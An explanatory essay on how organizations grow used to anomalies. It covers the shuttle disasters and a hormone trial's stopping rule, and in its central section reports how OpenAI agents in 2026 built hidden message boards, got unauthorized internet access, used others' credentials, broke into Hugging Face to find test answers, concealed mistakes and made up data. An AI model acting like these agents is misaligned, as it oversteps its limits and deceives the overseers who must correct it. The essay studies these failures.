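# Institutional defenses against habituation to AI anomalies

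## What it means to grow used to anomalies, and five defenses against it

Complex technology regularly does things its designers did not plan. Most of these events cause no harm, and people who have seen the same kind of harmless event many times tend to stop treating it as a warning. Sociologists and safety engineers know this habituation best from the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

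AI companies now face the prospect of the same problem. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (September 2026), citing a report by the news site Axios, put the number of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of thousands. In these incidents, models acted outside the limits their developers had set during the companies' own internal tests, and most caused no known tangible harm. People get used to events this frequent and this harmless.

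Much of the concern is about AI agents, models that take many steps toward a goal with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Because they can act this way, their mistakes can have effects well beyond one conversation. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains this in its account of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Developers publish their test findings in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for acting on such findings. It sets the safeguards required at each level of capability or risk, so a model with dangerous hacking skills, for example, needs stronger protection before release. Barkett and colleagues object that the companies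 define, apply and enforce these policies themselves.

### Anomalies, near misses and precursors

An anomaly is behavior of a system that its designers did not intend or expect, whether or not it does harm. This definition is deliberately broad. It covers a rubber seal that erodes slightly when the design allows no erosion, as well as the OpenAI models that, according to the company's September 2026 disclosure, covered up mistakes and made up data. An engineer can measure the seal against a specification, but AI models often have no comparable standard, and Barkett and colleagues concede that the line between a worrying anomaly and ordinary behavior is frequently unclear.

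A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as an almost complete progression of events that one more event would have turned into an accident. A precursor is an event that is part of a known path to an accident, and analysts can score it by how close it came to causing one. The Academy's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts all conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents as precursors, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reserves the word for events above a stated severity.

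Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes, and so feel safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define the near misses they study as good outcomes that depended on chance, and find that these can lead to either complacency or action. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur become complacent, underestimate the next hazard and take more risk.

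The alarm threshold is the level of severity or frequency at which an organization must act on an anomaly. The National Academy of Engineering committee, writing about thresholds for reporting, warned that a high or very precise threshold lets dangerous events go unreported, especially events nobody anticipated, while a low one produces so many false alarms that staff conclude the reporting system is worth little. The committee added that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology. AI developers face this problem because their technology is very new.

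Threshold drift is a rise in the alarm threshold that comes from familiarity and not from evidence that the anomaly is safe.

### How a threshold drifts

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this happens. She called it the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes this process in the case of the O-rings, the booster seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Vaughan found in the files that engineers repeatedly identified an anomaly as a sign of danger, analyzed it and then redefined it as an acceptable risk, and that each acceptance followed by a safe flight became a precedent for the next.

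Vaughan initially suspected misconduct, but she had to discard that hypothesis because the engineers and managers had followed the agency's rules and agreed with one another that it was safe to fly. Drift of this kind is hard to catch from inside because checking for broken rules won't reveal it.

Suppose the first anomaly has severity 1 and each later one is 15 percent worse than the one before. If the organization compares each anomaly only with its predecessor, and its alarm goes off only when the new one is at least 20 percent worse, the alarm never goes off. With a fixed limit at twice the starting severity, the alarm goes off at the sixth anomaly, which has a severity of about 2.01.

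| Step | Severity (1.15 to the power of the step) | Alarm at 20% worse than predecessor | Alarm at fixed limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 1.15 | silent | silent |
| 4 | 1.75 | silent | silent |
| 5 | 2.01 | silent | fires |
| 8 | 3.06 | silent | fires |
| 10 | 4.05 | silent | fires |

After ten steps, severity has quadrupled without setting off the relative alarm. In general, if severity grows by a fraction *g* at each step and the relative alarm requires a jump of *r*, the alarm never fires as long as *g* is smaller than *r*, however large the total becomes. An alarm with a fixed limit *L* fires at the first whole step at or above ln *L* / ln(1 + *g*). If growth were 5 percent a step, an alarm with a limit of 2 would still fire, but not until step fifteen.

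Some organizations have written the relative rule into their procedures. In *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, Leveson and Katz (2004) criticized definitions under which any anomaly became "in family", meaning within normal experience, once someone had accepted or waived it, whether or not it met the requirements. They saw the result in the foam that repeatedly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and eventually led to the loss of *Columbia*.

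Their paper also warns against relying on fixed limits alone. In a batch of computer chips under test, one drew less than 2.5 milliamperes on a supply line where the specification allowed 25, so it passed. But it differed from the other chips cut from the same wafer, and failure analysis found a fault in it. A good alarm system therefore needs both an absolute limit to catch slow growth and a comparison with past behavior to catch sudden changes that stay below the limit.

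Actual anomalies also do not increase smoothly, so someone watching them occur sees noise rather than the trend shown in the table. *System Effects*, Vaughan's comparison of the two shuttle losses, describes signals that were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none and the latest repair seemed to have worked. Other signals were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. Once damage became frequent, its regularity suggested that the machine was behaving as predicted.

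### Drift and justified relaxation

A rise in the alarm threshold can be justified rather than a sign of drift. Repeated harmless outcomes are evidence of safety, and an organization that ignored them would keep wasting attention on trivial faults. But they are weaker evidence than they feel. After *n* independent and similar trials without an accident, a statistician can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only accident rates above roughly 3/*n*. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*, a record that, taken alone, was compatible with losing about one flight in nine. Even that estimate is optimistic if the anomalies are getting worse or the operating conditions are changing, because the trials are then no longer similar.

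Engineering analysis can justify relaxing a requirement in a way that a run of good outcomes cannot. Leveson and Katz would let an organization relax a requirement only after it has found the anomaly's mechanism and root cause, bounded the worst case, and analyzed safety and performance within those bounds. The analysis may well show that the original requirement was stricter than necessary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program had tolerated the foam problem "without sufficient engineering justification".

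The practical test is whether the organization specified, before the events, what evidence would justify relaxing the threshold, and who then judged that evidence. Without a standard set in advance, almost any quiet period can look sufficient to people who want to proceed. It also matters who judges, because a manager with a launch date has a stake in the answer.

This test can give the wrong verdict, because evidence named in advance may prove irrelevant, particularly with a technology nobody understands well, and an unplanned relaxation may prove correct. The test does settle who carries the burden of proof. Barkett and colleagues propose a companion test for written policies: revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. They call this a partial discriminator, which is reasonable because a rival's release and new test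 results can arrive in the same month.

### Five defenses

Drift happens only when people class an anomaly as routine, compare it with the wrong standard, explain it to their own satisfaction and forget how far they have moved from where they started. The five defenses interrupt this process at different points.

Fixed criteria replace the wrong standard. A fixed criterion is a written condition, set before the event, that triggers a stated action when met. It does not change when the last anomaly turns out to be harmless. It fails if it is based on the wrong quantity or set at the wrong level. It also fails through waivers, which are formal decisions to proceed although an event has met the criterion. At NASA, a waiver was a signed and recorded document that followed an extra review, so an organization can waive the same criterion repeatedly without breaking its rules. For this reason, Barkett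 and colleagues doubt that new rules will do much on their own.

An accident board is separate from both operator and regulator, and investigates accidents to find causes rather than assign blame. Without one, the people who accepted an anomaly usually also explain it. A board that may examine only accidents can act only after the harm has occurred. Its advice may also be only partly adopted. The presidential commission on *Challenger* asked for a safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety bodies, and Vaughan records that NASA created the office but did not give it that authority.

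Preoccupation with failure acts earliest of the five defenses, when somebody decides whether an oddity is worth mentioning. It is the habit of treating small failures as signs of larger ones, which researchers ascribe to high-reliability organizations, those that run hazardous operations with very few accidents. The habit is hard to sustain. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, dealt with routine anomalies informally because, according to Barkett and colleagues, the plant could not have kept treating each one as a potential crisis. Hospital practitioners also save effort this way. *Fix and forget or fix and report* found that, in the encounters it examined, they nearly always fixed the problem in front of them and did not report it.

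Rotating outside reviewers brings in people who did not help accept earlier anomalies. This reduces the familiarity threat, the risk that a reviewer grows too close to, or too trusting of, the organization under review. In an interview in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital employee recalled a clinician who noticed on arrival that the process for obtaining blood for transfusion was looser than at his previous workplaces, and who said that after a little while there one simply accepts it. But newcomers also know less. NASA's external safety panel was independent, yet it inspected infrequently and did not hear of problems that the agency's own engineers did not consider serious. Even a new reviewer will quickly adopt the organization's threshold for concern if they see only what it selects.

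In long-run severity tracking, staff score every anomaly on one scale and keep the scores for years, so that they can compare the tenth event with the first and not only with the ninth. The record depends on good reporting, and the scale can drift if raters grow more lenient. The system's design also matters. Vaughan, citing the commission's report, relates that the tracking system NASA used before *Challenger* picked out only anomalies "outside the data base". Under such a rule, every anomaly that enters the record makes the next one like it less visible. Tracking also needs a fixed criterion for action, because without one staff may watch severity rise for years with no duty to act.

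### What would show that a defense works

The most direct evidence that a defense works would be a lower accident rate in organizations that use it than in similar ones that do not. Accidents are so rare that this difference would be nearly impossible to detect. Suppose each organization in an industry has a serious accident once in a hundred years, and a defense halves that rate. By a standard sample-size calculation, a study with 5 percent significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would need about 4,700 organization-years with the defense and as many without it. Ten companies would take more than 900 years to provide that much data.

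Researchers therefore look at precursors, which are far more common than accidents. The National Academy of Engineering committee held that trends in precursors can show whether safety is improving when accident data are sparse or absent, and whether a corrective action has worked. Raw counts are hard to interpret, though, because a rise in reports may mean that the system is getting more dangerous or that the staff have become more alert. A successful campaign for preoccupation with failure should raise the count. Severity scores help if the people who assign them do not run the system. An organization could also mix incidents from different years, remove the dates and have its staff rate them again. If today's staff rate the old incidents as milder than their predecessors did, and no new evidence explains the change, the threshold has drifted.

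Decisions can also show that a defense had an effect, as when a criterion halts work that managers would otherwise have continued, or when a new reviewer reopens an anomaly that insiders had accepted and analysis then finds it dangerous. Such cases do not prove that an accident would have followed, and a stop that prevents an accident looks much the same afterwards as an unnecessary one.

The published record consists mostly of failures. Barkett and colleagues chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them fully, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. Vaughan could trace nearly a decade of O-ring decisions through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, which reached the National Archives because a presidential commission had the power to demand them. Organizations that notice their drift and stop in time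 seldom have to hand over their files. Hindsight makes the bias worse, since people who know the outcome tend to believe that the warning signs were obvious.

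## The signs OpenAI passed over before the Hugging Face attack, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went from leaving notes for one another to breaking into another company's servers. Employees saw several of the steps along the way. Before July 19, the company is known to have halted the tests involved only once, for about two days.

Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's account of its own conduct, a technical report published on August 26 that includes a dated chronology. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the early warnings came before July 7.

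### From a note to an attack

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a file for its task but could not reach it. It left a note in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages shared by many agents, asking for the file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart came to use the store as a message board. OpenAI does not report that any employee noticed at this stage.

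On May 26, agents used the store to get onto the internet from an environment where OpenAI had not allowed it. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the observation. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered three further cases of misbehavior on May 25, including a model that had used somebody else's exposed access key without permission.

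On May 28, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on detecting, triaging and reporting critical safety incidents. But the company's incident response plan had no protocol for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI did not promise one until after the attack.

Agents gained administrator access to the package store on June 26. The next day a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required, and it continued with the agents still in control of the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face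 breach* (2026) counts this decision among the missed warnings.

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity knocked the store out of service. Responders investigated on July 5, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt it with tighter access and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or why communication between the agents mattered. Restarting was reasonable if the only problems were a broken service and a security hole, since both had been fixed.

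The repair lasted about a day. By July 8, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. On July 10 they found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. The agents were looking for answers to their test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

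Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and on July 20, a week after the attack ended, investigators connected that activity to it. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

### Habituation, poor information flow or missing monitoring

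The decision of June 27 is the best evidence for habituation. Responders understood what the agents were doing, but the on-call staff still advised letting the evaluation run. The activity may have looked ordinary to them. OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a long-standing problem in all current leading models, and staff would have expected some hacking in an evaluation of hacking skill. But OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons or any earlier decisions they relied on. People who had never seen agents build a message board could have made the same decision through inexperience. To establish threshold drift, an investigator would need records that staff had once treated similar events as more serious.

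OpenAI found the kind of pattern that can lead to habituation. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the rate of its more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Staff tracking only the overall rate could have missed this change. But OpenAI made these measurements after the attack, so they don't show that anyone was watching at the time and grew used to the behavior.

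The evidence for poor information flow is much stronger. On July 5, the leaders did not know a fact that the internal team had observed in late May and the responders had observed on June 27. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident. It says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which is slightly stronger than the "could have" in the technical report published the same day.

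Neither document explains why the news did not reach more senior people. Habituation could be the cause, since people seldom report what seems normal to them. The hospital staff who fixed problems without reporting them were saving effort in much the same way. OpenAI's chronology would look the same whether an employee thought the message board trivial or was alarmed by it but had no obvious person to tell. Poor information flow also cannot explain June 27, when the people advising on whether to stop had the essential facts.

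The third explanation is that OpenAI did not run its automated monitors on these evaluations. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most internal coding. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to make them better at finding this kind of behavior. Even if it is right, the page would have come after the alerts of June 27 and July 5, neither of which led to a lasting stop. Missing monitoring is a good explanation for why the agents went undetected from their return to the internet on July 8 until July 19, eleven days later, but it does not explain why work continued after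 people had seen what was happening. Poor information flow is the strongest explanation for the restart on July 7. Habituation is a plausible but unproven explanation for the response to the June 27 alert.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI's handling of another episode is more direct evidence of how it judged behavior that seemed familiar. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 agent posts there and published their findings on September 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives a number closer to 18,000. OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it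 had not disclosed the episode.

According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's explanation was that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported. This is classification by precedent, which means deciding how to treat an anomaly by finding an earlier one it resembles. NASA did the same when it called an anomaly "in family" because it resembled one that had already been accepted. Outsiders can only guess whether staff made such a comparison for the June 27 alert, but OpenAI itself gave the comparison as its reason in the wiki case, which makes that case the clearest documented example in the events of 2026.

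The resemblance may have been real, but events of the same kind can differ greatly in scale or in whom they affect. In a July post quoted by the newsletter thezvi, for example, OpenAI had described unwanted behavior that it observed in a long-running model during limited, monitored internal use. The wiki, by contrast, belonged to somebody else, and thousands of posts had buried it. If resemblance to a published case is enough to keep a new one private, each disclosure also makes the public less likely to hear about the next case of the same type, which may be worse.

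This example is limited evidence. The decision was about disclosure, and staff may have taken the wiki seriously inside the company. OpenAI also gave its reason only after outsiders had exposed the episode. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, so resemblance may not have been their only motive. The company plainly had no criterion set in advance. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

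### New rules for stopping and restarting

After the attack, OpenAI promised to write down which model behaviors require escalation and how to respond at each level of severity. Its examples of such behaviors include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. It also promised to specify which teams must respond, who may pause or end an activity, and who may approve restarting it. In August it was still developing the severity levels, and its report contains no numerical thresholds for them.

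In the most specific change, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff of alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

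The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff facing a severe alert need a reason to continue, and the only acceptable one is that the alert is false. If the behavior is real, having seen it before doesn't justify continuing. The rule therefore directly defends against habituation, provided that the alert is ranked as severe. It also relies on people who may be tired or unsure. OpenAI says it is building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

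OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack. For models in the more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools.

### The disclosure framework and its six cases

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its disclosures until then had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited until it could collect several cases into one report.

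Any employee can now flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
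| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed date |

The tracks sort cases by the work they require rather than by their danger. A trivial case and an alarming one can share a deadline, and the worst incidents are likely to have none. OpenAI places the Hugging Face attack on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company may issue an early notice, that legal and security duties can delay the details, and that overruled employees can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which suggests that the current ones rely heavily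 on judgment.

The six cases published with the framework are a sample of the incidents the company had been holding. In two, models wrote improper instructions, some meant to conceal mistakes, into the summaries they use to continue long tasks. In the third, a model used the exposed key and then made up the figures it had failed to find. In the fourth, models uploaded files to public sites without asking the user. The fifth was the message board in the package store. In the sixth, agents shared a workbook over the public internet although their instructions restricted them to local files.

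OpenAI disclosed some of these cases long after they happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the uploads to October 2025. OpenAI found the misuse of the key on May 25 and disclosed it about sixteen weeks later. Its standard has since become more cautious. Under the expanded monitoring, the workbook case from April would now rank as P0, the highest priority, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

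Mediafax also reports that, in the concealment case, OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions that the reports in the set describe single instances and don't show how often models misbehave.

### What the new rules would have caught in May

If these measures had existed at the start of May, the dates they took effect would have depended on how staff ranked what they saw.

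| Measure | Likely first date | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rules for agent behavior | About May 26 | The internal team recognizes coordination and internet access as listed triggers |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | July 10 at the latest; possibly May | OpenAI's estimate covers only the July activity |
| 30-minute rule | June 27 | The security alert ranks among the most severe |
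| Named authority to approve a restart | July 7 | That person learns of the message board |
| Disclosure framework | June 3 or June 11 | An employee flags the case on May 26 and it avoids the slowest track |

The escalation rules offered the earliest realistic chance to act, more than six weeks before the attack, because a person had already seen both behaviors and OpenAI lists both as examples of what may require escalation. The rules would not have helped on May 12, because no employee is known to have seen the first note.

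It is harder to say whether the 30-minute rule would have helped on June 27. Responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm under the rule, and a pause that day would have come two weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI wrote the rule for its chain-of-thought monitors, and this alert came from a different security tool. Staff who saw no need to stop the evaluation might also have ranked the alert too low for the rule to apply.

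The leaders who handled the July 5 incident already had authority but lacked the earlier observations, so naming a decision-maker for the restart would have changed little by itself. A rule that nobody may approve a restart without reviewing all previous reports about the same system would have addressed the problem more directly.

The June disclosure dates assume that the disclosure period starts when an employee flags the case. OpenAI might have met those dates for the message board alone, but it may not have met them for the internet access. Cases that involve a third party tend to go to the track without a deadline, and on May 26 agents also used other people's exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI has not linked that activity to the July attack. The wiki incident would probably have gone to the same track, since the site belonged to someone outside the company.

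## Stopping rules set in advance: a hormone trial and the Challenger launch waivers

When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that an evaluation could continue, the company had no written protocol for the behavior they were seeing. A criterion fixed in advance provides one, but it works only if people obey it. In 2002, medical researchers stopped a large hormone trial because its results had crossed a limit they had written years earlier. In 1985, a NASA manager put a formal hold on shuttle launches and then waived it for every flight until *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986.

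### The hormone trial and its monitoring board

The Women's Health Initiative was a research program of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In one of its trials, 16,608 women past menopause took either a daily pill of estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Earlier observational studies had suggested that hormones cut the risk of heart disease by 40 to 50 percent, according to *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002). The researchers planned to test this over about 8.5 years and named breast cancer as the main harm to watch for.

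An independent data and safety monitoring board reviewed the results twice a year. Its members were outside experts who could see how each group was faring, while the participants and clinic staff could not. The board could recommend stopping the trial, and the institute's director then decided.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the board got its rule. Statisticians invented sets of possible results for a point about two thirds of the way through the trial, and board members said whether they would stop, continue or be unable to decide. The statisticians then drew up limits that matched those judgments. The board formally approved the plan in early 1998, shortly after the first official analysis, but the plan had been nearly final for a year.

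Under the plan, the board would consider stopping for harm only if the results for one disease crossed the boundary set for it and a "global index" also pointed toward overall harm. The index recorded the time to each woman's first serious event from a list that included heart disease, stroke, several cancers, hip fracture and death from other causes.

### Why repeated looks need a stricter limit

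A board that checks the data many times has many chances to mistake chance variation for a real effect. Statisticians express the difference between two groups as a *z* score, which is the difference divided by its standard deviation, the typical size of the variation that chance produces. If a pill has no effect, *z* has a 5 percent chance of falling outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 at any single look. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 percent. Each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree, which keeps the chance below the 23 percent that five independent looks would give.

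The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a correction in 1979. For *K* planned looks, their boundary at look *k* is

z_k = C × √(K/k)

where *C* is a constant chosen to keep the false-alarm rate over all the looks at 5 percent. For five looks *C* is about 2.04, and the boundaries are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04.

Under this formula, the excess of cases needed to stop the trial is the same at every look. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and 40 new cases of a disease appear between looks. If the pill does nothing, the excess of cases in one group has a standard deviation of √(40*k*), the square root of all cases so far, and *z* is the excess divided by that number. Multiplying the boundary by √(40*k*) therefore gives the excess needed to stop the trial. The *k* cancels out, which leaves C × √(40*K*), or about 29 cases. Because the total number of cases is even,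 the excess must be even too, so the smallest excess that reaches the limit is 30.

| Look | Cases so far | Split that stops the trial if the limit is always 1.96 | O'Brien-Fleming boundary | Split that stops the trial under O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 27 to 13 | 4.56 | 35 to 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 49 to 31 | 3.23 | 55 to 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 71 to 49 | 2.63 | 75 to 45 |
| 4 | 160 | 93 to 67 | 2.28 | 95 to 65 |
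| 5 | 200 | 114 to 86 | 2.04 | 115 to 85 |

An early cluster of cases has to be extreme to stop the trial, which protects against panic. By the last look, the correction requires only one extra case. The limit of 30 also stays the same however many uneventful looks come before, so it still applies to a board that has grown comfortable. This protects against complacency, as the fixed limit does in the earlier example of anomalies that worsen by 15 percent at a time.

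### The boundary that the board obeyed

The hormone trial's designers planned 15 interim analyses and a final one. They accepted a higher false-alarm rate for harm than for benefit because the participants were healthy volunteers. At the tenth analysis, the breast cancer boundary was −2.32, where negative numbers mean harm. The O'Brien-Fleming formula gives that value when *K* = 16 and *C* is about 1.83.

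In early April 2002, the trial's statisticians calculated a score of −3.19 for breast cancer, which was past its boundary, and −1.62 for the global index, which was past its limit of −1. The board was not due to meet for eight weeks, so the statisticians ran an unscheduled analysis with two more months of data. The breast cancer score eased to −2.92, still well beyond the boundary. On May 31 the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial, and the institute's director, who was at the meeting, accepted. The women had been in the trial for an average of 5.2 years.

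Early results could easily have made the board complacent. In their first two years of follow-up, women on the pill had 37 breast cancers and women on the placebo had 47. In the fourth and fifth years, women on the pill had 74 and women on the placebo had 34.

Protection against false alarms also made the trial slower to stop. By early 2000, simple comparisons for heart disease and stroke had passed 1.96 in the direction of harm, and a board using that limit at every look would have had grounds to stop two years sooner. The trial's final estimate was 19 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year, or about 16 among the 8,506 women assigned to the pill for each additional year the trial ran.

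### The dispute over the breast cancer result

The published figures looked weaker than the score that had stopped the trial. The Writing Group reported 166 breast cancers on the pill and 124 on the placebo, a rate 1.26 times as high. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.59, just reaching 1.00, the value for no effect. A second interval, widened to allow for repeated looks at the data, ran from 0.83 to 1.92.

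The gap arose because the two analyses weighted cases differently. The designers had assumed that hormones would take years to cause cancer, so the monitoring score gave early cases almost no weight and increased the weight over ten years. The published analysis counted all cases equally because that was easier to understand. Some readers then questioned whether the increase was real. Anderson and colleagues concede that including the planned score in the main results might have prevented this doubt.

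*Progesterone from ovulatory menstrual cycles is an important cause of breast cancer* still describes the original increase as small and non-significant, and suggests that the progestin revealed tumors that already existed. The Writing Group's own breakdown gives critics some support, since women who had never used hormones before the trial showed almost no increase. But *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports a ratio of 1.28 after longer follow-up, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.48, which excludes the value of 1 that would mean no effect. The board was probably right that the pill raised the number of diagnosed cancers. It is less certain how the pill did so and in which women, but the board did not have to settle that before acting.

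### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built from stacked segments. At each joint, a primary O-ring and a backup kept hot gas from escaping. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that both organizations responded to damage to the rings by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

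| Flight | What engineers found afterward | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Primary rings had eroded in both boosters | Accepted more erosion, citing a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches and a test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring | Called the risk acceptable |
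| April 1985 | A primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded by 0.032 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it |

The paperwork shows Vaughan's finding that each accepted flight became a precedent. After the January 1985 flight, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis for managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project. The analysis had been cut to one page by the time it reached the headquarters review. That page justified the risk partly by citing the review that had accepted the 1984 damage. It also relied on the backup ring, although NASA had formally declared in December 1982 that the ring could not be counted on as a backup.

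The April 1985 damage was almost twice the calculated maximum and should have ended the practice of accepting such damage. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint. Under a 1980 Marshall definition, an open problem with a critical part blocked launch until engineers resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

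Mulloy applied a looser test. He testified that the constraint required him to present the latest damage at each review and check that it was within the program's experience. This replaced a fixed criterion with a comparison to earlier damage, which by then included a ring that had failed to seal. Mulloy agreed when a commission member said that "as the experience went up, your criteria for, say, flight went up too".

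Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On five of them, the rings of the nozzle joint, which the constraint covered, came back with erosion or signs of heat. The commission found no record of a waiver for *Challenger*'s final launch. In December, after Marshall's engineering director asked for old items to come off the problem list, Thiokol had asked NASA to close the problem, though nobody had solved it. Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed on January 23, five days before the launch.

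### Who can waive a criterion, and who hears of it

Both criteria left room for discretion. In the trial, the monitoring board could have advised continuing after the boundary was crossed, and the institute's director could have overruled the board. But the people who ran the trial could not have decided to continue on their own, and the director would have known he was setting aside a limit. At NASA, Mulloy imposed the constraint, judged whether each flight met it, and waived it. He was also responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly.

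According to the Rogers Commission, his superiors Jesse Moore, the head of shuttle flights at headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, did not know of the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to inform Aldrich's office of launch constraints, so on this point the commission differs from Vaughan, who found that managers had followed the rules.

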